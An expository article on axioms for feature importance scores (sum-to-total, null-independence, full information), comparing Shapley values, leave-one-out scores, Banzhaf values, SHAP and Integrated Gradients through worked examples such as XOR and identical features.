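# Three axioms for feature importance scores: sum-to-total, null-independence and full information

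## What a feature importance score measures

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much one input variable, or *feature*, matters to an outcome that someone wants to predict or explain. The outcome is called the *target*, $Y$. In a hospital dataset, the features might be age, blood pressure and lab results, and the target might be whether a patient returns within a month.

People compute these scores mainly to find features they can drop and features that deserve a closer look. Dropping features that contribute nothing can make a prediction model faster and sometimes more accurate. A high score is not evidence that a feature causes the outcome. A symptom, for example, can predict a disease very well without causing it.

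Different methods often give different answers on the same data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) train a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on a dataset of daily bike rentals with 731 observations and 12 features, then score the features with two common methods. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began make the top six under both methods, but in a different order, so an analyst can't tell which feature matters most.

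One response is to write down conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable score should meet and check which scores meet them. Three such axioms concern what the scores add up to, which features get zero, and how much total credit the features share when they fully determine the target. Stating these axioms exactly requires a way to measure the value of a *set* of features and a rule for deriving scores for single features from those values.

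### Datasets, predictions and models

A *global* score describes a feature's role across a whole dataset, while a *local* score describes its role in one prediction, such as a high predicted risk for one patient. The two can differ. For example, blood pressure may matter a great deal across all patients but hardly at all for a patient whose reading is average.

A feature importance score can describe either the data or a model. Suppose a dataset contains the same column twice and a model uses only the first copy. A score for the model should give the second copy zero, because changing it never changes a prediction. But both copies carry the same information about the target, so a score for the data should treat them equally. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call the model-based kind of relevance functional and the data-based kind statistical. They argue that no single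 definition of importance is correct for every purpose, and that a user should first decide what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant.

Confusing the two can lead to errors. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent random numbers, $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $X_1 - X_2$. That prediction is always zero, and its expected squared error is 1. A popular method, permutation importance, shuffles the column for $X_1$ and measures how much the error grows. Shuffling makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, which never happens in the data, so the error rises to 3 and $X_1$ gets a score of 2. This score correctly describes how the model reacts to such inputs, but it is wrong as a description of the data, because $X_1$ carries no information about $Y$.

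### The worth of a set of features

A *value function* assigns every set $S$ of features a number $v(S)$ that measures how much those features together reveal about the target. In each of the three versions below, $v(S)$ ranges from 0 to 1, and the empty set has value $v(\varnothing) = 0$.

**The Berkelmans-Pries dependency.** This measure, from Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, is the average shift in the distribution of $Y$ that comes from learning the features, divided by the largest shift possible. For discrete variables the average shift is

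$$\mathrm{UD}(X_S, Y) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y) \right| .$$

For each combination $x$ of feature values, the inner sum compares the probabilities of $Y$ before and after learning $x$. The outer sum averages the result over all combinations. The largest shift comes from learning $Y$ itself. If $Y$ turns out to be $y$, its probability rises from $p(y)$ to 1 and all the others drop to 0, a total change of $2(1-p(y))$. Averaging over $y$ gives the denominator:

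$$v(S) = \frac{\mathrm{UD}(X_S, Y)}{\mathrm{UD}(Y, Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{UD}(Y,Y) = 2\Big(1 - \sum_y p(y)^2\Big).$$

The result is 0 exactly when $Y$ is independent of the features in $S$, and 1 when those features determine $Y$. It is undefined when $Y$ is constant, because there is nothing to learn about $Y$.

**Mutual information divided by entropy.** Entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how uncertain $Y$ is; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, $I(X_S;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing the features reduces that entropy on average. The value function is the fraction of uncertainty that disappears:

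$$v(S) = \frac{I(X_S; Y)}{H(Y)} .$$

Statisticians call this the uncertainty coefficient. Berkelmans and colleagues point out that it is undefined for some continuous targets. If $Y$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the continuous version of entropy is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

**The share of variance explained.** For a numerical target, the best guess of $Y$ from the features (in squared error) is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$. The value function is the variance of that guess as a share of the variance of $Y$:

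$$v(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

This is the population version of the $R^2$ of a regression, with the best possible function in place of a straight line. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) uses only the numerator, so its scores are in units of variance.

These three are not equivalent, as two small calculations show. In the first, $Y$ is a fair coin flip and the feature is a noisy report of it that is right three times out of four. In the second, the feature is a fair coin that affects only the spread of $Y$: on tails $Y$ is 0, and on heads it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance.

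| Value of the single feature | BP dependency | Mutual information / entropy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy report, right 3 times in 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Feature that changes only the spread | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |

The 0.50 for the noisy report can be read as the probability of seeing the true flip, because a report that is right three times in four behaves like one that shows the true flip half the time and an unrelated coin otherwise. Berkelmans and colleagues require a dependency measure to equal this probability in such a set-up, and the uncertainty coefficient fails this requirement. The zero in the last column matters more for the axioms because it shows that whether a feature "adds nothing" depends on the value function. The conditional mean of $Y$ is 0 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the feature explains none of the variance, although learning it cuts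 the three possible outcomes to two on heads and to one on tails.

A fourth option is the reduction in prediction loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, take the expected loss of a constant prediction and subtract the expected loss of a prediction from the features in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

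Here $\ell$ is the loss and $f_S$ is the model's average prediction given the features in $S$. The formula can describe either a model or the data. For a particular trained model, $v(S)$ measures how much the features in $S$ reduce that model's loss. If the best possible model is used for each set, $v(S)$ measures how much the features reduce the lowest achievable loss. The fourth option then gives the same values as two of the others before they are divided by their maximum. Cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for predicted probabilities) gives mutual information, and squared error gives variance explained.

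All of these formulas use true probabilities, which an analyst has to estimate. This is difficult for continuous data. Berkelmans and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from a process with a true dependency of about 0.621 and sorted the values into bins. As the number of bins increased, their estimate of the dependency first fell and then rose. The axioms apply to the true quantities, so a method can satisfy them and still produce inaccurate estimates.

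### From sets to single features

With $n$ features, a value function $v$ produces $2^n$ numbers, which an importance score must reduce to $n$. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) stress in *Beyond Shapley Values* that choosing how to do this is separate from choosing $v$, and matters less, because no rule for dividing credit can fix a badly chosen $v$.

The building block is the *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to a set $S$ that doesn't contain it, which is the gain $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ from adding $i$. In the simplest problems this gain is the same for every $S$, so it is the obvious score. Usually it depends on $S$. A feature may be worth a lot alone but nothing once a similar feature is present, or useful only in combination with another feature.

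The *leave-one-out score* uses just one of these gains, the one for joining last:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. It is the worth lost by removing feature $i$ from the full set. Covert and colleagues discuss it as feature ablation. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman call it LOCO, for "leave out covariates", and recommend a slightly modified version over more elaborate scores. Their main argument is that the chief alternative, the Shapley value described next, is far more complicated and costly to compute and offers little in return. They also credit LOCO with a clear meaning: with variance explained as the value function, it is the drop in $R^2$ from doing without the feature.

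The *Shapley value* uses all the gains. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and in 1953 proved it to be the only rule that meets a certain set of four axioms. For features it works as follows:

1. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time.
2. Credit each feature with the gain in $v$ at the moment it joins.
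3. Repeat for every possible order and average each feature's credits.

In symbols, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. With three features, the weight is $1/3$ when $i$ joins first, $1/3$ when it joins last, and $1/6$ when only one particular feature comes before it.

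Owen and Prieur trace the version of this idea that averages gains in $R^2$ to a 1980 book by Lindeman and co-authors. Covert and colleagues apply the same rule to the reduction in a model's loss and call the result SAGE. The main practical drawback is the amount of computation, since the exact formula needs the value of all $2^n$ sets of features, about a million for 20 features. The software in *xplainfi* (2026) therefore estimates SAGE from a random sample of orders.

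### Two examples

Two very small datasets illustrate most of the issues. Each has two features and a target that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In the *XOR example*, the features are two independent fair coin flips, and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict $Y$, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ, but the two coins together determine $Y$.

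In the *identical-feature example*, both features and $Y$ equal the result of the same fair coin flip. Either feature alone determines $Y$, so the other adds no further information.

| Set $S$ | $v(S)$, XOR | $v(S)$, identical features |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are the same for the BP dependency, mutual information divided by entropy, and the share of variance, because each set either determines $Y$ or is independent of it, and the three value functions agree in both cases. Any difference in scores in these examples therefore comes from the rule for dividing credit.

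A feature's leave-one-out score is the value of both features together minus the value of the other feature alone. This is $1 - 0 = 1$ for each coin in the XOR example and $1 - 1 = 0$ for each copy in the identical-feature example.

For the Shapley value there are two orders to average. In the XOR example, whichever coin joins first gains 0 and whichever joins second gains 1. Each coin is first in one order and second in the other, so

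$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With identical features the first to join gains 1 and the second gains 0, and the average is again $\tfrac{1}{2}$ each.

| Score of each feature | XOR | Identical features |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone, $v(\{i\})$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

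The value of a feature alone misses the importance of the XOR coins, and the leave-one-out score misses that of the copies, even though either copy would be a perfect predictor. The Shapley value detects both, but it gives the same scores in the two cases, although both coins are needed and either copy can be dropped. The scores match because reversing an order turns "joins after these features" into "joins before them", which exchanges the two columns of the value table, and an average over all orders is the same in either direction. Someone deciding which measurement to stop paying for would want the leave-one-out score here, not the Shapley value.

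Both examples also show that a feature's score depends on which other features are in the dataset. Removing one XOR coin lowers the Shapley value of the other from 1/2 to 0, while removing one of the copies raises the value of the other from 1/2 to 1.

In the local version of the XOR example, the model computes the exclusive-or perfectly, and $v(S)$ is its average prediction given the observed values of the features in $S$. This is the value function of SHAP, the best-known method for explaining single predictions. With no features known, the average prediction is 1/2, so $v(\varnothing)$ is no longer zero. When the coins differ, the prediction rises from 1/2 to 1, and each coin gets half of the increase, a Shapley value of 1/4. When they match, the prediction falls to 0 and each gets $-1/4$. These local scores average to zero over the dataset, although the global score of each coin is 1/2,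 so users who want a global summary often average the absolute values instead.

### The three axioms

Call $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the worth of all features together minus the worth of none, the *total*. Call a feature *null-independent* if its marginal contribution is zero for every set of other features. The axioms are then:

- **Sum-to-total:** the scores of all features add up to the total.
- **Null-independence:** a null-independent feature gets a score of zero. (A stronger form adds that no other feature does.)
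- **Full information:** on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores add up to 1 whenever the features together determine the target.

Game theorists call the first condition efficiency and a null-independent player a null player. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "null-independence" to distinguish the property from ordinary independence. Each XOR coin is independent of $Y$ but not null-independent, because it contributes 1 once the other coin is known.

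Pries and colleagues proved all three properties for one score, the Shapley value with the BP dependency as its value function. This global score describes data and doesn't need a prediction model. Sum-to-total follows directly from the Shapley value. Full information then follows because the BP dependency equals 1 when the features determine the target. For null-independence, they proved the stronger form, using the fact that adding a feature never lowers the BP dependency. Since no gain is negative, an average of zero means that every gain is zero.

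The leave-one-out score does worse. The total is 1 in both examples, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 for the XOR coins and 0 for the identical features, so sum-to-total and full information both fail. Every null-independent feature gets zero, because the gain from joining last is one of the gains that must be zero for such a feature. The stronger form of this property fails, because the identical features also get zero even though each can determine $Y$ by itself.

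## Sum-to-total and importances as shares of a whole

If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ under any method, the sum-to-total axiom is

$$\sum_{i \in N} s_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

### Why the Shapley value adds up

The proof starts with a single order. Suppose three features join in the order 2, 3, 1. Feature 2 gains $v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)$, feature 3 gains $v(\{2,3\}) - v(\{2\})$, and feature 1 gains $v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})$. In the sum of these gains, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{2,3\})$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. That leaves $v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which is the total. The same thing happens with $n$ features. If $P_k$ is the set of the first $k$ features in the order, then

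$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[v(P_k) - v(P_{k-1})\big] = v(P_n) - v(P_0) = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

When features are added one at a time, their gains form a telescoping sum that equals the total in every order. The Shapley value averages each feature's gains over all $n!$ orders, so the averages also add up to the total.

This argument puts no condition on $v$, so it works even when some gains are negative. The orders don't need equal weight either. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any probabilities over the orders produce scores that add up to the total. Game theorists call the set of all such scores the Weber set. For the XOR coins, putting all the weight on one order gives 0 to the coin that joins first and 1 to the other, which still adds up to 1.

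Leave-one-out scores take each feature's gain from a different order, one where that feature comes last, so the intermediate values don't cancel when the gains are added. The scores therefore add up to 2 for the XOR coins and 0 for the identical features, instead of 1. If a feature's gain can only shrink as more features join before it, its leave-one-out score is at most its gain in any order, so the sum can't exceed the total. If gains can only grow, the sum can't be less than the total. A dataset can mix both patterns, and then the sum can be above or below the total, or happen to equal it.

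The Banzhaf value, another score surveyed in *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), also fails the axiom. It averages a feature's gains over all $2^{n-1}$ sets of other features, with equal weight for each set. With two features, this equals the Shapley value. If the features are three fair coins and the target is 1 when the number of heads is odd, any two coins reveal nothing about the target, but all three determine it. Each coin gains 1 when it joins the other two and 0 when it joins any of the three smaller sets. Its Banzhaf value is therefore 1/4, and the three scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1. With ten such coins, the scores would add up to about 0.02.

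### Shares of $R^2$ in regression

Statisticians were looking for scores of this kind long before machine learning researchers began using the Shapley value. Linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the features, and $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. Grömping (2007) reports in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that people who commission statistical analyses often ask for a breakdown of $R^2$ by feature.

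If the features are uncorrelated, there is one natural breakdown. Correlation spoils it. For two features with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$, the explained variance is

$$\beta_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2\sigma_1\sigma_2\rho .$$

The last term depends on both features, and the methods differ in how they divide it. Suppose $Y = 4X_1 - X_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance to divide is $16 + 1 - 4 = 13$.

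| Rule | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the feature alone | 12.25 | 1 | 13.25 |
| Leave-one-out score | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| Gains when $X_1$ joins first | 12.25 | 0.75 | 13 |
| Gains when $X_2$ joins first | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Coefficient times covariance with $Y$ | 14 | −1 | 13 |
| Average over both orders | 12.125 | 0.875 | 13 |

Hoffman proposed the rule in the fifth row in 1960. It scores each feature by its standardized coefficient times its correlation with the target. These products always add up to $R^2$, but they can be negative. In the example, $X_1$ gets more than all of $R^2$ because $X_2$ gets a negative share. Pratt's 1987 paper "Dividing the Indivisible" defended the rule with a set of axioms that no other rule satisfies. One axiom concerns a group of equally correlated features with equal effects on the target. If an analyst adds up $m$ of them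 to make one new feature and the other $n$ to make another, the importances of the two new features should be in the ratio $m$ to $n$. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, finds this axiom plausible only when the features are uncorrelated, in which case every rule that divides up $R^2$ satisfies it anyway. Pratt's present-day supporters treat a negative share as a sign of something unusual that the analyst should investigate before drawing conclusions.

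The last row is the 1980 method of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, which is the Shapley value for variance explained. Its original justification was ad hoc and did not use game theory. With two features, the method gives each half of the shared term and moves part of the larger individual term to the other feature. In the example, $X_1$ gets $16 - 2 - 1.875$ and $X_2$ gets $1 - 2 + 1.875$. Researchers in several fields reinvented the method under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. Stufken pointed out the link to the Shapley value in 1992, and Lipovetsky and Conklin derived the same method from game theory in 2001.

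Grömping collected four criteria from this literature:

- **Proper decomposition:** the shares add up to the variance that the model explains.
- **Non-negativity:** no share is below zero.
- **Exclusion:** a feature with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero.
- **Inclusion:** a feature with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share.

Proper decomposition is the sum-to-total axiom applied to regression. Grömping considers both it and non-negativity indispensable, and rejects the Hoffman-Pratt rule because its shares can be negative. The method of Lindeman and co-authors meets every criterion except exclusion, which Grömping doesn't think is always desirable.

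### The case for shares

Sum-to-total gives the scores a scale. A score of 12.125 means little alone, but it is 93% of a total of 13. If no gain is negative, every Shapley value also lies between zero and the total. Pries and colleagues prove this for their score, so its values lie between 0 and 1. They note that nobody can properly interpret a score of 4.2 without knowing the upper or lower bound.

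Sum-to-total also implies that adding a new feature leaves the sum of the scores unchanged if the feature adds nothing to what the existing features jointly reveal about the target. The sum rises only when the features together reveal more. Other scores lack this property. If a dataset has one perfect predictor, adding an exact copy of it raises the sum of each feature's value on its own from 1 to 2 and lowers the sum of the leave-one-out scores from 1 to 0. The guarantee covers only the sum, so individual scores can still change when a copy is added.

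Il Idrissi and colleagues make the boldest claim for sum-to-total, which game theorists call efficiency, under the heading "Efficiency is all you need". They argue that the other axioms behind the Shapley value only govern how to turn $2^n$ set values into $n$ scores and give little reason to trust the scores as explanations, whereas sum-to-total connects the scores to something the analyst chose to study. They recommend first choosing a quantity of interest, such as the variance of a model's output, then a value function that equals this quantity for the full set of features, and only then a rule for dividing it. They suggest that SHAP is popular mainly because its scores break down a prediction, and less because of the particular way the Shapley value does so.

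This is a good reason to want the axiom, but the axiom ties the scores to only two of the $2^n$ values of the value function, $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$. Value functions that match on those two can differ on all the others and produce very different scores with the same sum.

A feature's share of the variance also doesn't predict the effect of an intervention. Grömping warns that people who ask to break down $R^2$ often want to decide what to change, and that an intervention can alter the correlations between features as well as the feature it targets. In the example above, suppose the equation $Y = 4X_1 - X_2$ describes causes and $X_1$ doesn't respond to changes in $X_2$. Holding $X_2$ constant then raises the variance of $Y$ from 13 to 16, because $X_2$ was partly offsetting $X_1$. The Shapley value still gives $X_2$ a positive share of about 7%, whereas Hoffman's negative share, though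 odd, has the right sign here.

### How little the axiom rules out

Giving each of the $n$ features $1/n$ of the total satisfies sum-to-total, even though this split ignores every other value of $v$. Giving the whole total to the feature whose name comes first in the alphabet also satisfies it.

Two more of the Shapley value's axioms require that null-independent features get zero and that interchangeable features get equal scores. Adding them doesn't help much. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule that meets both and still divides the total equally among all features that are not null-independent. The Shapley value's fourth axiom, linearity, excludes this rule. It requires that if $v$ is the sum of two other value functions, the scores for $v$ are the sums of the scores for those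 two.

Rescaling is another easy way to satisfy sum-to-total. Any nonnegative scores that aren't all zero can be multiplied by a constant that makes them sum to the total. For the XOR coins, this turns leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1 into 1/2 and 1/2, the same as the Shapley values. It doesn't work for the identical features, whose leave-one-out scores are both zero. In the regression example, rescaling turns leave-one-out scores of 12 and 0.75 into about 12.24 and 0.76. With two features, rescaled leave-one-out scores always equal the scores from a more elaborate method that Feldman proposed in 2005, which averages over orders with weights that depend on the data.

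However, rescaling makes the scores harder to interpret. Before rescaling, $X_1$'s score of 12 was the amount by which dropping $X_1$ would reduce the explained variance. The rescaled score of 12.24 has no such meaning, and the multiplier used to get it depends on all the features in the dataset. Rescaling scores to sum to 1, whatever the total, is worse because readers can no longer tell how poorly the features predict. If the features explain only a tenth of the variance, their scores, as fractions of the total variance, should sum to 0.1.

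Sensible methods can divide credit differently even when their scores add up to the same total. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, a model adds two independent features, $X_1 + X_2$, and doesn't use a third feature that is correlated with $X_1$. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16. A rival method, proportional marginal effects, gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so sum-to-total doesn't determine whether the third feature should get 16% of the credit or none. Grömping's 2015 review compared methods on data from 182 Swiss provinces, where five features such as education and infant mortality predict a fertility index. All the methods ranked education first, apart from one whose results depend on the order of the features, but the shares differed greatly, even among methods whose shares add up to $R^2$. Grömping predicts that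 statisticians will never agree on a unique allocation when features are correlated.

Sum-to-total is much more restrictive when combined with the right axioms. Game theorists call a score a *semivalue* if it meets all the Shapley axioms except sum-to-total. There are infinitely many semivalues, including the Banzhaf value, and each is a weighted average of marginal contributions. Adding sum-to-total leaves only the Shapley value, as *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) recounts.

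Researchers dispute whether that is a good reason to choose the Shapley value, especially in data valuation, where the "players" are training examples and the aim is often to find bad ones. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) describes sum-to-total as more controversial than the other three axioms, and *Beta Shapley* (2021) calls it "not essential" in machine learning. The reason in both papers is that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the sum but not the ranking, and many uses need only the ranking. Experiments cited in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution* found that other semivalues often do better than the Shapley value in practical tasks.

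Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so a ranking doesn't need the sum-to-total axiom. This doesn't explain why other semivalues do better than the Shapley value, because they aren't multiples of it. They weight small and large sets differently, which can change the ranking. A user who prefers Banzhaf rankings but wants shares can still rescale the Banzhaf values whenever their sum is positive. The rescaled values are no longer linear in the value function, because the multiplier changes with it.

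*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) contrasts cost-sharing games, where sum-to-total is essential because the shares have to cover the bill, with the study of voting power, where there is no bill to cover and sum-to-total isn't required. If a committee needs a unanimous vote, each member has a veto, and one member's veto is no weaker because the others have one too. Asking where the explained variance came from is like dividing a bill, while asking which features a predictor can't do without is like asking which members have a veto. Each coin in the XOR example has a veto in this sense, because the predictor needs all of them.

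### Gains that arise only jointly

The more basic objection is that importance may not be additive. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect it to be, particularly when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) repeats the concern and extends it to correlated features.

The XOR coins show the problem clearly because all of their worth is joint. Game theorists measure such joint gains with *Harsanyi dividends*. The dividend of a set is its worth minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets, so it measures what the set adds beyond its parts. Each XOR coin has a dividend of 0, and the pair has a dividend of 1. The Shapley value divides every dividend equally among the members of its set, so each coin gets half. But any other division, such as 90% to one coin and 10% to the other, would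 also satisfy sum-to-total, and no measurement of the coins could show that each supplied half of the information. A separate axiom, equal treatment of interchangeable features, favors the even split.

Kumar and colleagues give a version in which the features don't look interchangeable. A model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. Unless every feature is known, the average prediction is zero, so only the full set has any value, and each feature gets $1/d$ of the prediction. With feature values of 10, 1 and 1, the prediction is 10 and each feature gets 3.33. Sum-to-total and equal scores for interchangeable features are enough to force this result without linearity, although Kumar and colleagues present it as a problem with linearity.

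The equal scores make some sense, because doubling any one of the three values would double the prediction. But they don't show that the model multiplies the values, since a model that added three separate contributions of 3.33 would get the same scores.

Sum-to-total can also make indispensable features look unimportant. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) compare scores for finding which patient characteristics predict how well a treatment works. They note that a variable's Shapley value will be close to zero if it is predictive only in combination with all the others. If there are 20 coins and the target depends on whether the number of heads is odd, each coin has a Shapley value of 0.05 but a leave-one-out score of 1, because the other 19 are useless without it.

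Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things. Suppose a beetle can grow long wings only at a certain temperature, and either of two mutations is enough to produce them at that temperature. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among all three causes doesn't match how people explain things.

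They don't compute any scores, but the scores for a beetle with both mutations are easy to work out. Let a set be worth 1 if it contains the temperature and at least one mutation, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, so the preferred explanation does get the highest score. Leave-one-out gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, which matches Lipton's view exactly. These scores also happen to add up to the total.

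Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that it is unclear what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, or whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. If the value function is variance explained, 7.2 has a definite meaning. It is the average amount of variance that the feature adds over all orders in which features can be added, though no single addition or removal need change the explained variance by 7.2. The leave-one-out score is clearer for one removal at a time, but the scores can't be added to find the effect of removing several features. For example, removing both XOR coins lowers the value function by 1, even though each coin has a score of 1.

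Verdinelli and Wasserman also give a formula in which the Shapley values are the $n$ numbers whose sums best approximate the worth of every set, by weighted least squares. The weights, which they call non-intuitive, become infinite for the full set, so the approximation must be exact there, which is equivalent to sum-to-total. For smaller sets it can be far off, so the shares don't determine what those sets are worth. With scores of 1/2 each, the approximate worth of a single feature is 1/2 in both of the two-feature examples, but the true worth is 0 for an XOR coin and 1 for an identical feature.

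As a remedy, Grömping recommends reporting each feature's *joint contribution* alongside its share. The joint contribution is the feature's value alone minus its share. It is $-1/2$ for each XOR coin and $+1/2$ for each identical feature, so it distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values. An older method, commonality analysis, divides $R^2$ into $2^n - 1$ parts instead of one share per feature. Three features give 7 parts and ten give 1,023, and Grömping doubts that so much detail is worthwhile in an analysis that is still crude.

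Another remedy is to score groups of features. Naudot and colleagues treat each group as a single player, whose features all join at once, and apply the usual formulas. If the two XOR coins form one group, the group gets 1 and no credit has to be divided between them. The Shapley values of the groups still add up to the total, and having fewer players leaves fewer sets to evaluate. But the analyst has to choose the groups in advance, and Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings. A high group score is also ambiguous, since the features may work only together or may each be valuable alone.

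## Sum-to-total when one prediction is explained

When scores explain a single prediction, the total is the difference between the model's output for that input and a reference output. With $f$ for the model and $x$ for the input, the axiom becomes

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f_{\text{ref}} .$$

If a model predicts a 30% risk of default for a loan applicant, and the reference is the 12% average over all applicants, the scores for income, debts and the other features must add up to 18 percentage points.

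The axiom needs the reference because, without it, the scores for a model that outputs 5 for every input would have to sum to 5. Such a model uses none of its features, so each feature should get zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also derives a contradiction from the axiom without a *baseline*, which is an input whose output serves as the reference. Work on neural networks usually calls the axiom "completeness", and the literature on SHAP calls it "local accuracy".

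### SHAP: the average prediction as reference

As in the local XOR example, SHAP uses the Shapley value with the average prediction given the known features as its value function:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The value function equals the average prediction over the dataset when no features are known, and $f(x)$ when all of them are. The scores therefore add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, by the same telescoping sum that proves the axiom for any Shapley value.

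Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one set of additive scores has local accuracy and two further properties. One is that features missing from the input get zero. The other is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that all its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result more formally. However, the scores are unique only once the analyst has decided what a missing feature means. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average above, but often approximate it by treating the features as independent, which means filling in the missing values without regard to the known ones. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

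The conditional version and the version that ignores correlation can give very different scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 and the input is $(2, 0)$. The output is 2 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 1.5. The conditional version gives 3.25 for $x_1$ and −1.75 for $x_2$, while the version that ignores the correlation gives 1.75 and −0.25.

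A correct sum is also no evidence that the scores are accurate. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, fits the scores by weighted regression on a sample of feature sets and imposes the sum as a constraint, so the scores add up however small the sample is.

### Integrated Gradients: a line from a baseline

The *gradient* of a model with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. Used as an importance score, the gradient can be zero even when the feature affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example equivalent to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because the function is flat there.

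Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

At each point on the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the full change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating each feature's term separately gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the full change. In the one-feature example, the score is 1.

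The scores sum to the same total along any smooth path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline corresponds to averaging over paths that switch one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same total differently, even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

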